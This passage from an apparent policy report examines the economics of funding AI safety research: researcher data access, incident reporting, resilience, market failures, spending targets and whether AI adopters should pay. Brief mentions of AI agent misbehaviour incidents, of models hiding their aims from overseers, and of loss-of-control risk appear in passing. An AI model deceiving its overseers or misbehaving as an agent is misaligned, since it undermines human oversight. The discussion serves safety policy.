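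Strauss and colleagues propose a tiered access system for high-risk uses of AI. A company would use a secure connection to share event logs, records of what the system did at each step, and details of the model, such as its version, training methods and known limits. Researchers could then check, for example, whether a failure began after a model update.

Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. This arrangement would go further than the audits that six developers have agreed to, because it would also give independent researchers regular evidence from systems in use.

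Privacy is an obvious objection. Conversations with a chatbot may include medical problems or company secrets, and someone can sometimes work out who wrote them even after names are removed. Strauss and colleagues suggest using differential privacy for the event records, which adds random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person.

The noise also hides rare failures. If it typically changes a count by about ten, a national total of 3,000 failures would still be clear, but nobody could reliably distinguish three failures in one hospital from none. Researchers studying rare harms would need to combine data from many adopters or work with the original records inside a secure facility.

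The second objection is legal liability. Detailed logs could contain evidence that a company's system treated one group unfairly or manipulated its users, and a victim's lawyer would want to see them. Strauss and colleagues think companies will need some legal protection to share this evidence. But too much protection would leave victims worse off.

American banking law offers a narrower model. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, and the law protects them from lawsuits over reports made in good faith. A similar rule for AI could protect a company from being sued for sharing a log, while still letting victims sue over the harm itself. But banks' reports are confidential, so this precedent supports reporting to a regulator more than giving academics access.

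The third objection is trade secrecy. Logs can expose the prices and procedures of a company that uses an AI system, and details of a model's training could help a competitor. A secure facility that checks results for confidential information before releasing them would reduce the risk. An independent reviewer should decide what can be released, because a company with a veto could use secrecy as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

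Strauss and colleagues expect that providing access will cost companies little, because existing monitoring tools already record much of the information in similar formats. They are probably right about the software, but checking the data for private information, negotiating contracts and running a secure facility could cost much more, especially for a small hospital.

Incident reports raise some of the same problems, but they are a more realistic first step because they cover only a few events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases, with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Investigators would ask what drove the agent's behaviour and how that arose from its training and the conditions it worked in. METR has already documented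 dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

Casper and Mindermann compare shared incident reporting to competing aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. The comparison is helpful, but aircraft accidents are usually hard to miss, while an AI system can give thousands of people bad advice without anyone connecting the cases. Reports also need to include how much a system is used, because 50 failures in 1,000 transactions are alarming, while 50 in 10 million may be a better rate than human staff could manage.

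A funded project could set up a secure data service with ten or twenty adopters in one industry. It would produce a common format for incidents, failure rates adjusted for how much each system is used, and studies of why the worst failures happened. Adopters are essential because they can link an agent's action to its result. Without that link, researchers might know that an agent changed 5,000 prescriptions but not how many changes were wrong.

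### Preparing for failures that prevention misses

Some failures will happen whatever developers and adopters do beforehand. Preparing for them is known as societal resilience. It can mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone with dangerous instructions from an AI model still can't get the materials for a biological weapon. It also includes fixing software flaws faster, teaching people to recognise AI scams, and making sure hospital staff can still work when a system goes down.

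*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats resilience as a society's ability to adapt to AI through a repeated three-step process. For example, a hospital that has prepared for one kind of software failure will need to update its plans when it starts using AI agents.

The strongest recent case for putting more money into this work comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. Aligning individual models and restricting access to them will therefore not be enough, because some people will misuse a model and some systems will fail. They want several kinds of defence, and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

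They also think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI has effects more than the pace of technical progress will. If they are right, institutions have some time to prepare, but it will help only if someone starts the work. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a safeguard that works only while one company controls access may not last long.

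Other writers doubt that resilience will be enough. One thinks new AI abilities could quickly become dangerous in many areas, and that governments may need to restrict what companies release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* responds to this view. It favours resilience measures that need no such restrictions, and discusses why governments have been slow to pay for them. The better approach depends partly on the harm. A bank can recover from a bad week of fraud, but a society might not recover from an engineered pandemic, so preventing the worst cases would still be very valuable.

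The claim that resilience is the most neglected defence is plausible but hard to confirm. Kapoor and his colleagues made it while announcing STABL, a non-profit that will work on resilience, so they have an interest in more funding for it. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes spending on preparing institutions as a tiny fraction of spending on more capable AI. The same would be true of most other safety research, so this comparison doesn't show that resilience is the most neglected defence.

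Some parts of this area are also more neglected than others. OpenAI, ARIA and others are putting substantial money into cybersecurity, but it is much less clear who is funding research into whether a hospital could cope if its AI systems failed for three days.

Training nurses in a backup procedure or buying spare equipment may prevent more harm than another study. Research is most useful when nobody knows which preparations work, or how badly an institution would cope without them.

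*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* sets out indicators for assessing how vulnerable and how resilient a country or other social group is to AI risks. A government could use the results to decide where to prepare first. But a high score would be more convincing if researchers had checked that places with high scores recover faster from failures.

Researchers need adopters' help to test how well staff can work without an AI system. A hospital could turn off its dosing software for a day, with extra staff on duty, and measure how many mistakes staff make and how long they take to return to calculating doses by hand. Repeating this in 20 hospitals would show which preparations helped most. Each hospital would have to pay for the extra staff and accept some disruption, while most of the benefit would go to hospitals that took no part.

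## Why does the market leave some safety research unfunded?

Companies that build or use AI pay for work that helps their own products sell, and tend to neglect work that mostly benefits rivals or the public, which includes much safety research. For example, a hospital that tests how well its staff cope without AI mostly helps other hospitals, so each hospital has a reason to wait for somebody else to run the test.

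### What customers and reputation already pay for

A shop whose chatbot insults people will lose sales, and the developer of the underlying model may then lose the shop as a customer. Fixing the chatbot improves one product, and the company that does it can keep the training data and the improved model to itself, so this kind of work needs no subsidy.

Companies also do some safety work that no law requires. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some also pay outsiders who report flaws. Concern for reputation probably explains part of this, though fear of future laws and the views of their own staff may matter too. There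 is little evidence of how well these practices work.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that markets discipline companies fairly well for small risks and for accidents that hurt buyers, but much less well for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours an insurance mandate, so he has an interest in finding gaps that insurance could fill. But the distinction is plausible whatever one thinks of insurance, because people who aren't customers can't punish a company by ceasing to buy from it.

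Customers can reward safety only when they can detect it. A hospital choosing between Epic's sepsis tool and a better one would have had trouble telling which was better, so the maker of the better tool might have earned nothing for its extra work.

AI companies also share a reputation. Trout compares a possible AI disaster to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant, and expects it to damage the whole industry. Suppose such a disaster would cost AI companies $10 billion in lost business, including $2 billion for the company responsible. That company has a financial reason to prevent its own $2 billion loss, but not the $8 billion that other companies would lose.

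### A shared research budget, worked through

When a company publishes a good way to detect deception in AI models, its rivals can use the method the same day. Economists call this benefit to others a spillover. *Position* (2025) argues that the largest developers should have to release small versions of their models for outside research. It applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that private companies invest less in ideas than society would want because other people can copy them.

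*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes a similar argument about training data that improves safety, but points out that free riding depends on how customers respond to safety. If they strongly prefer the safer model, a developer will pay for the data but then have a good reason to keep it secret, so other developers' models won't become safer.

The following example is hypothetical. Ten identical firms use the same kind of AI system, and its failures cost each of them L/n^β, where n is the number of safety studies that anyone has published. The number β measures how quickly research reduces the loss. Each study costs p, so a firm that thinks only of itself wants the n that minimises

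L/n^β + pn

It stops when another study would save it less than p, which gives

n = (βL/p)^(1/(1+β))

Suppose L is $200 million, β is 0.5 and a study costs $100,000. One firm acting alone would fund 100 studies. The next study would save it about $99,300, slightly less than the study costs, so the firm wouldn't fund it. That same study would save the ten firms about $993,000 in total.

Adding firms doesn't increase the number of studies funded, because they all want the same 100 studies. If one firm has already paid for 60, the others want only 40 more. If the ten firms decided together, they would count all ten losses, which replaces L with 10L in the formula. They would want 10^(1/(1+β)) times as many studies, or about 4.6 times when β is 0.5.

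| | Each firm decides alone | Ten firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 100 | 464 |
| Total cost of research | $10 million | $46 million |
| Loss per firm | $20 million | $9.3 million |
| Research and losses, all ten firms | $210 million | $139 million |

An agreement would save the firms $71 million, but each would be tempted to leave it. If one firm stopped paying its $4.6 million share and the other nine kept paying, its own losses would rise by only about $0.5 million.

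The gap is smaller when β is higher. The firms would want about eight times as many studies together as alone if β were 0.1, and 3.2 times as many if it were 1. The gap also shrinks when losses are unequal. If one firm bore half of all the losses, it would buy 292 studies by itself, while the other nine would buy none. The most advanced AI developers are few and large, so they may pay for a fair amount of research that their rivals can use. The problem is likely to be worse among adopters, because 1,000 hospitals with equal losses would together want 100 times as many studies as any one of them would buy.

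### Start-up costs, outsiders and races

Some research needs a large initial investment before it produces any benefit. Suppose a shared test centre would cost $15 million and save each of ten firms $2 million. The centre is worth building because it would save $20 million in total, but no firm would build it alone. Eight firms could split the cost and still each save money, so every firm can hope to be one of the two that pay nothing. Trout lists high initial costs and spillovers as reasons why AI companies do too little safety research.

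The ten firms in the example bore all the losses themselves. If outsiders lost the same amount, society would want 737 studies, but the firms would fund only 464 even if they cooperated perfectly. Courts can close some of this gap by making companies compensate their victims, but a company can't pay more than it has. One with $5 billion in assets risks $5 billion, whether it causes $6 billion of damage or $100 billion. The prospect of a government rescue makes it even less cautious.

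Competition adds pressure to move quickly. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Each developer expects the others to race regardless and thinks it may be safer than they are, so it races too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's charter states the company's concern about a late-stage race without time for adequate precautions. The paper suggests that developers work together on safety research.

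Joint research would deal with spillovers but wouldn't remove the reward for finishing first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: companies prefer profits sooner, ignore the danger they impose on others, and want to beat their rivals. It also cites a model in which splitting the industry among more companies moves resources from safety towards speed.

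Safety research from outside the competing firms might make racing less attractive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. If either firm goes above that level, both risk a disaster, and the further it goes, the greater the risk. A race is the only stable outcome when the disaster risk, the pace of safety progress and the firms' current earnings are all low. Only restraint is stable when they are high, and either can happen in between.

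In that model, faster safety progress favours restraint. Trager worries that developers will instead use better safety methods to release their models sooner. Neither view is based on data about what developers do. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, which strengthens the case for external verification.

### One developer and many adopters

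Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much safety ordinary business incentives would produce. One developer rents a language model to several competing adopters, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model cuts their costs, but it sometimes gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then pays a fine or loses customers. Both sides can buy extra training data to make such accidents rarer. They act in this order:

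1. The developer chooses how much safety data to buy.
2. The developer and each adopter bargain over a fee.
3. Each adopter chooses how much safety data to add.
4. The adopters decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

For each unit it sells, an adopter's cost before the fee is

a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

Here k is the adopter's own safety data and n is the developer's. The cost a would remain even with a perfectly trained model, while b is the part of the cost that more data can reduce. The parameter ρ, which is between 0 and 1, reflects that the developer's data is less specific to the adopter's task. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units of the developer's data are worth 10 of the adopter's own. However, the developer's data helps every adopter, while an adopter's data helps only that adopter.

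Bargaining gives the developer a share of what each adopter gains from the model. If the developer and an adopter have equal bargaining power and agree on a subscription, safety data that saves the adopter $1 million raises the fee that adopter pays by about $500,000. The developer therefore has a reason to invest in safety data even though it pays nothing when an accident happens.

Competition makes adopters invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An adopter with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains much less. Tsoy's formulas give the following results when β is 0.5 and the adopters' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1):

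| Number of adopters | Their safety target, compared with the level best for industry profit | Compared with the level best for profit and consumers' gains from trade |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% higher | 17% lower |
| 10 | 152% higher | 4% higher |

The last column leaves out harm to consumers that fines don't cover, so it doesn't show that ten adopters spend too much on safety. Stronger competition can also reduce safety spending by lowering profits, which leaves less to gain from each improvement.

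The developer may invest too little because it pays for all of its data but receives only part of the savings. Suppose ten adopters each aim for 10 units of safety data, data costs everyone the same, ρ is 0.5, and the developer and adopters have equal bargaining power over a subscription. The developer then buys about 5 units and each adopter adds 7.5, for a total of about 80. If the developer bought 24, each adopter would need only 5 more, and the total would fall to 74. The products would be equally safe in both cases, but the industry pays 8% more in the first because each adopter buys data that the developer could have bought once for all of them.

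If there are enough adopters, the developer may invest so much in safety that the adopters add nothing, and its investment alone determines how safe the products are. That level of safety can be above or below the one that maximises industry profit, depending on the developer's bargaining power and how strongly the adopters compete.

When the developer buys too little safety data, the adopters would gain as a group by paying it to buy more. They don't, because each negotiates separately, after the developer has already chosen its safety data, and because each would benefit from data that the others had paid for.

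Making the developer share the adopters' existing liability wouldn't change this. In an extension of the model, the developer raises its fees to cover the cost, and safety stays the same. Adding new liability does raise safety if better training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly reduces profits, and safety spending may fall with them.

The model has important limits. It assumes that adopters are identical and that AI saves them too little for one to drive the others out of business. In the main version, the developer has no liability. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only faults that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language or unqualified advice.

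The findings therefore apply best to everyday product safety. They probably understate the shortage of published research, because Tsoy's developer can charge all the companies that benefit from its data, while a developer that publishes a new way to test models can't charge the rivals that use it.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A government might respond by requiring adopters to meet a minimum safety standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can backfire. In its simplest model, a developer and one adopter first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, and the adopter can raise that level. Revenue rises in proportion to safety, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

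If they split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

| Rule | Developer adds | Adopter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adopter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adopter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adopter 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Requiring the adopter to meet a minimum safety level of 0.49 can reduce safety, even though the product would have reached 0.50 without the rule. The developer can stop investing in safety and leave all of that investment to the adopter. The adopter still makes a tiny profit, so it meets the minimum and does no more. A lower minimum can do more damage, and one of 0.38 would cut safety to 0.38.

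Strong rules for both companies double safety and raise both companies' profits. Without rules, the two companies couldn't rely on a promise to reach the same result, because the adopter moves last and would gain by doing less than it agreed to. Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard for adopters never reduces safety investment, though a very strict one may lead them not to use AI at all. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of direct competition between adopters.

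The timing of the bargain probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer agrees on its share of revenue before investing, so it earns nothing extra by saving the adopter work. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and can then charge the adopter for the work saved. Contracts between real companies could resemble either. A regulator who doesn't know which model fits better would be safer setting standards for both developers and adopters than relying on a weak rule for adopters alone.

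### How much spending would be right?

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) set the best-known target in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They published the call a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, according to Insurance Journal, and *Science* published the paper in May 2024. They justified the figure by the size of the stakes and didn't calculate it. The target was useful as a statement of priorities, but a company could meet it by relabelling ordinary product work as safety.

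Another way to set a target is to compare the safety gained with what people give up for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that uses 50% of its computing power to build more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. In the main scenario, AI advances over 18 months from automating programming to outperforming top experts, with a 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of control. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51%, while customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

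These percentages depend on assumed risks and an assumed return on safety research, so they are not forecasts. Gan's comparison of where the computing power for this research should come from is more useful. Taking it from customers is cheaper if they could quickly use all the computing power freed when the most capable model is finished. But one leading developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. With a share that high, Gan finds it cheaper to slow down work on new capabilities, which is closer to what the 2023 paper proposed.

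*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate for society as a whole. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also notes that the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

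Jones's main case assumes a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction in ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The calculation places no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

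| Change from the main case | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one extra population of today's size | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, including an extinction risk of 0% to 2%. That risk range is low by the standards of AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% or 10% in a survey Jones cites. Average spending across the simulations came to 8.1% of GDP.

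In 33.1% of the simulations, however, the best amount was zero. Jones gives an approximate rule for when to spend nothing:

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, ξTW is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1%.

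The estimate covers spending on anything that reduces extinction risk, not only research. Slowing AI down, for example, would be expensive, just as most of the cost during the pandemic was lost business. Jones told Gilson that spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, would be justified. That is about 310 times what Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI in 2026, and the field couldn't hire enough researchers to use it soon. Jones's model also assumes that the first dollars achieve the most, which is wrong for research with high start-up costs. Because the model counts only extinction, it can't be used to decide how much to spend on safer dosing software.

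Whether spending works at all matters more than the exact percentage of GDP. The best budget was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations, and above zero but below 1% in fewer than 2% of them. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces extinction risk, and Jones simply tried values of ξ between 0 and 0.99. Research that showed which safety measures work would be valuable even if it prevented no harm directly, because it would help governments decide whether to spend far more than they do now.

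## Should the businesses that adopt AI pay for safety research?

Businesses that adopt AI have good reason to pay for research on how it fails in their kind of work, but little financial reason to pay for research on catastrophic risks. Almost nobody has asked them to fund either, because people who call for safety funding usually ask developers or governments to provide it.

New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* proposes that US agencies coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on AI for safety-critical uses. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) ask leading developers to pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. Insurance Journal reported a 2023 call for AI companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Gekker and colleagues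 recommend that governments and AI developers jointly invest in security measures that no company could justify alone.

Those who do address adopters ask them for things other than research funding. Fathom, an American non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, argues in *The Missing Layer* that the industries relying on AI should define what counts as safe. The essay *Don't just aim for frontier labs* urges organisations that use AI to employ people who understand its risks. Several of their arguments also support asking adopters to fund research.

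### Safety as a condition of adoption

One reason for businesses to pay for safety research is self-interest. Casper and Mindermann describe doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents, so research that settles those doubts could be worth a lot to businesses that are holding back.

A hypothetical group of 12 hospitals rents a diagnostic model to look for lung cancer in chest scans. The model would save $4 million a year if every hospital used it, but doctors at only three trust it, so it saves $1 million. A $500,000 study of the model's errors that persuaded doctors at the other nine to use it would pay for itself in two months. If the study showed instead that the model misses too many cancers on older scanners, the group would avoid harming patients and perhaps being sued.

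Some evidence suggests that such doubts are common. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two thirds of respondents named security and risk as the top barrier to using agents fully, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limits. But McKinsey sells advice on these problems, and the respondents worked on AI governance, risk or investment, so they were probably more alert to risk than their colleagues.

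Doubts about safety haven't stopped businesses from spending more on AI. Companies planned to double their AI spending in 2026, according to BCG (2026). In a July survey by EY (2026), 98% of senior leaders whose organisations were investing in AI reported a positive return. But only 23% said their organisation was spending $10 million or more, whereas 35% had expected to a year earlier. Safety worries, falling prices and slow projects may each explain part of that shortfall.

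A business with doubts about an AI system can also buy a monitoring product or wait for a better model instead of paying for research. Research makes sense when nobody already sells the information the business needs. For example, the 12 hospitals can't look up how often the model misses cancers in their patients, because somebody first has to compare its results with those patients' later diagnoses.

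### Who controls the risk, and who pays for failures?

Adopters decide what a model is used for and usually see its failures first. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* argues that safety work doesn't end with a product's maker, and gives examples from older industries. Since 2011, American regulators have expected banks to manage the risk that their financial models are wrong, including models they bought from other companies. Hospitals help detect side effects that drug trials missed.

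These precedents mostly require organisations to manage their own risks, which is less than paying for research that everyone can use. In practice the two overlap, because once the hospital group has compared the model's results with later diagnoses, it could publish the comparison as a study for other hospitals at little extra cost.

Adopters may also bear the legal liability for AI products. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* summarises a May 2026 meeting between businesses and congressional staff. David Reich, president of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, said that a health system assumes all the liability when it takes on an outside product. The media company Comcast NBCUniversal said that even large customers can't negotiate this liability away in their contracts with leading developers.

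That may overstate the problem. Software Strategies Blog, citing the research company Gartner, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic contractually protect customers against some claims over a model's outputs and intellectual property. Neither yet guarantees the transactions an agent carries out. An adopter that runs a model on its own computers takes on all the legal risk.

Liability gives the hospital group a reason to prevent failures, but the group could also respond by buying insurance or lobbying for a law that moves the liability to developers. It might even have a reason to avoid research, because a study that finds a fault could help a patient's lawyer, as detailed logs could.

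There is also a moral argument, which applies whether or not anyone sues. The hospital group saves money by using the model, while its patients bear the risk of a missed cancer and rarely have any say in whether it is used. It seems fair for the group to spend some of the savings on finding out which patients' cancers the model is likely to miss.

This duty covers only harms that the group's own use might cause, so it doesn't oblige a hospital to study whether AI could help someone build a weapon. The $500,000 could also pay for nurses, so a study that is unlikely to change any decision would be a poor use of a hospital's money.

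### Why not leave it to developers?

Developers create the models, profit from them and can retrain them, so many people think developers should pay to make them safe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause. He compares building the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, where the law makes blasters pay for the damage they cause even if they took reasonable care. A 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs proposes making the leading developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't afford to cover.

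These proposals suit dangers that come from the model itself, especially catastrophic ones, but are less convincing for ordinary failures in use. In the dynamite example, the manufacturer may have done nothing wrong, and the person who set off the explosion pays. A hospital that ignores warnings and uses a chest-scan model on children is in a similar position.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* warns that shared responsibility must not reduce the accountability of leading developers and governments. Funding from businesses that adopt AI could have that effect if developers used it as an excuse to spend less on safety research.

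*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* explains why outside money may change little when it funds work similar to what developers already fund. Developers fund safety work for as long as another dollar of it brings enough commercial benefit, so they may spend less when someone else contributes. Suppose a developer would spend $100 million on making its model's medical answers more accurate, and hospitals contribute $10 million towards the same work. If the developer then cuts its own spending to $90 million, total spending hasn't changed and patients are no safer. The hospitals would achieve more by paying for something the developer wasn't going to do, such as comparing its model with a rival's.

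Adopters can also reply that they already pay for safety through their access fees. Gartner (2026) expects users to spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026, up from $39 billion in 2025. If sellers put 2% of that into safety research, customers would be contributing about $1.3 billion, more than Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI in 2026.

The actual share is unknown, and paying a fee doesn't give a hospital any say over what the developer studies. Tsoy's model shows that fees don't necessarily fund all the safety work that adopters want as a group. The argument fails for an adopter that downloads and runs an open-weight model, since that adopter may pay the developer nothing.

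The best argument for using adopters' money is that developers have reason to avoid some research. A developer gains little from a study showing that its model misses more tumours than a competitor's, but a hospital choosing between the two models wants to know the faults of both. Koivula and Tlaie cite research showing that financial auditors tend to favour the management of companies they depend on for money, and safety researchers who depend on developers may do the same.

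A hospital's interests change once it has signed a contract for an AI system and told patients about it. The hospital may then prefer not to learn that it chose badly, or at least not to see the result published. Research funded by adopters would be more trustworthy if they agreed before the study began that the researchers could publish whatever they found.

### What the hospital group would pay for

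Three possible studies show how far the group's self-interest extends. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Study | Cost | Benefit to the group | Who has reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's errors on the group's own scanners and patients | $500,000 | $3 million a year | The group alone |
| How often the model misses a rare tumour | $3 million | $400,000 | Many hospital groups together |
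| Whether future AI systems would hide their aims from the people overseeing them | $10 million | $10,000 | Governments, philanthropies and developers |

The first study is a good investment even if every other hospital reads the results for free.

The second is too expensive for one group, which would also have too few patients. Suppose each group sees 12 people a year with the rare tumour, and the model misses it in about a fifth of them. Researchers would need about 250 cases to measure the miss rate to within five percentage points. One group would take about 20 years to collect them, and by then the model would be out of date. Twenty groups could do it in about a year for $150,000 each, though each would be tempted to let the others pay.

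Shared test data has similar economics. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that few public datasets exist for safety-critical uses of machine learning, although researchers need many. It recommends dividing each dataset's task into scenarios and stating how severe the harms in each could be. For chest scans, that would mean rating a missed early tumour as more severe than a false alarm that leads to one more scan. A single group might not have enough examples of each scenario, but 20 groups together could build a collection that every hospital and developer could use.

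Hospitals could also share the cost of checking new products. Reich told the congressional briefing that he wanted a federal seal of approval for medical AI because his staff spend so much time checking quality themselves. Someone would still have to develop reliable tests for the seal, and hospitals know which errors matter most to patients.

The third study might be the most valuable to society. If it reduced the expected worldwide losses from AI by $1 billion, 100 times its cost, and the hospital group bore one hundred-thousandth of those losses, the study would be worth only $10,000 to the group. A hospital also can't make up for a pandemic that somebody else started with a model's help. Even *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, which argues that most safety work should happen where organisations use AI, makes an exception for catastrophic misuse.

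### Small firms and careless use

Many adopters are too small to fund research or judge its quality. A family doctor's practice can't tell whether a proposed study of a diagnostic model has enough patients. Gusto, a payroll company that took part in the congressional briefing, serves small businesses with an average of seven employees. Even among the organisations McKinsey surveyed, nearly 60% named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to using AI responsibly.

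*Don't just aim for frontier labs* suggests that an organisation whose AI affects fewer than 1,000 people a week needs only one part-time person responsible for it, with the authority to stop its use. That person's limited time is a good reason not to expect every adopter to choose research projects. A small medical practice could still help by reporting failures, which would cost little and might reveal problems that large hospitals don't have.

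Businesses might also pay for research instead of using AI carefully. The hospital group could give $200,000 to a university, announce its commitment to safety and cancel its monthly check of the model's errors. There is no good evidence on how often this would happen, but many adopters already neglect basic precautions. McKinsey found that, for nearly every kind of risk, fewer organisations were acting on it than considered it relevant.

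The hospital group should therefore pay for its own checks before it gives money to anyone else. The checks protect patients immediately and produce the records that researchers need. A group that doesn't know how often its model is wrong can contribute little besides money to a joint study.

Another fair criticism is that adopters will favour their own short-term problems. The hospital group will want to study this year's model and its own patients, and may ignore a failure that would take ten years to appear. That is acceptable if other funders cover the rest. But a government might see hospitals and banks paying for safety research and cut its own funding, leaving less money for problems that no adopter has reason to study.

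### What adopters spend now

Published figures show adopters buying a growing number of safety and security products, but they don't show how much research adopters fund. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast spending on products that help organisations use AI safely and within the rules:

| Product | Forecast spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security for AI applications | $508 million |
| Controls on how staff use AI | $433 million |
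| Governance platforms, which help a company apply its rules for AI | $275 million |
| Gateways, which manage traffic between a company's systems and AI models | $251 million |
| Other products | $1,368 million |
| Total | $2,835 million |

The total is 83% higher than in 2025, and Gartner expects it to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027. It equals about 4 cents for every dollar that users spend on AI models and platforms. It is only 0.1% of all AI spending, which Gartner (2026) put at $2.6 trillion, but technology and cloud companies account for much of that spending, so the smaller percentage is a poor measure of how careful adopters are.

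The forecasts are also rough. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million, far more than the $275 million for governance platforms in the August forecast, though the two categories may not be the same.

Product sales support some research indirectly. *Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that the cost of unsafe products can create a large safety industry, as the cost of data breaches did for cybersecurity. If sellers of safety products put 15% of their revenue into development, they would spend about $425 million in 2026. Most of the results would probably stay private, though, and a company that sells gateways has little reason to measure how often diagnostic models miss tumours.

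Some adopters also spend heavily on staff and procedures. McKinsey found that organisations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI had better safeguards and were much more likely to report that AI had raised their operating profit by over 5%. This doesn't show that the safeguards caused the profit, because companies that can spend $25 million on responsible AI are usually large, and those already earning money from AI have more reason to protect that income.

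Demand for outside checks is weaker. Jacob Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that 52% of attendees at a Glasgow workshop named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. Pratt's organisation, Partnership on AI, attributes the low demand to unclear rules, fear of exposing confidential systems, and customers' limited knowledge of the risks and the services on offer. Assurance providers said customers requested monitoring after deployment least, although that is when a hospital would learn most about its own patients.

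Some adopters fund research directly, as Dow has done by supporting work on robot safety filters. But most of the companies that back large shared programmes, such as the UK's Alignment Project, sell AI.

Most adopters could afford only limited safety research on their own. Banks and other financial institutions planned to spend 2.0% of their revenue on AI in 2026, according to BCG, and industrial companies 0.8%. A bank with $10 billion in revenue would therefore spend about $200 million on AI. Setting aside 1% of that for safety research would provide $2 million a year, enough for several university projects. Most organisations in EY's survey spend less than $10 million on AI, so 1% would be under $100,000, which could help fund a study of rare failures but not pay for all of it.

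### Which areas suit adopters' money?

Deployment-stage research is the best match, because adopters hold much of the evidence and can act on the results. Other areas suit particular industries.

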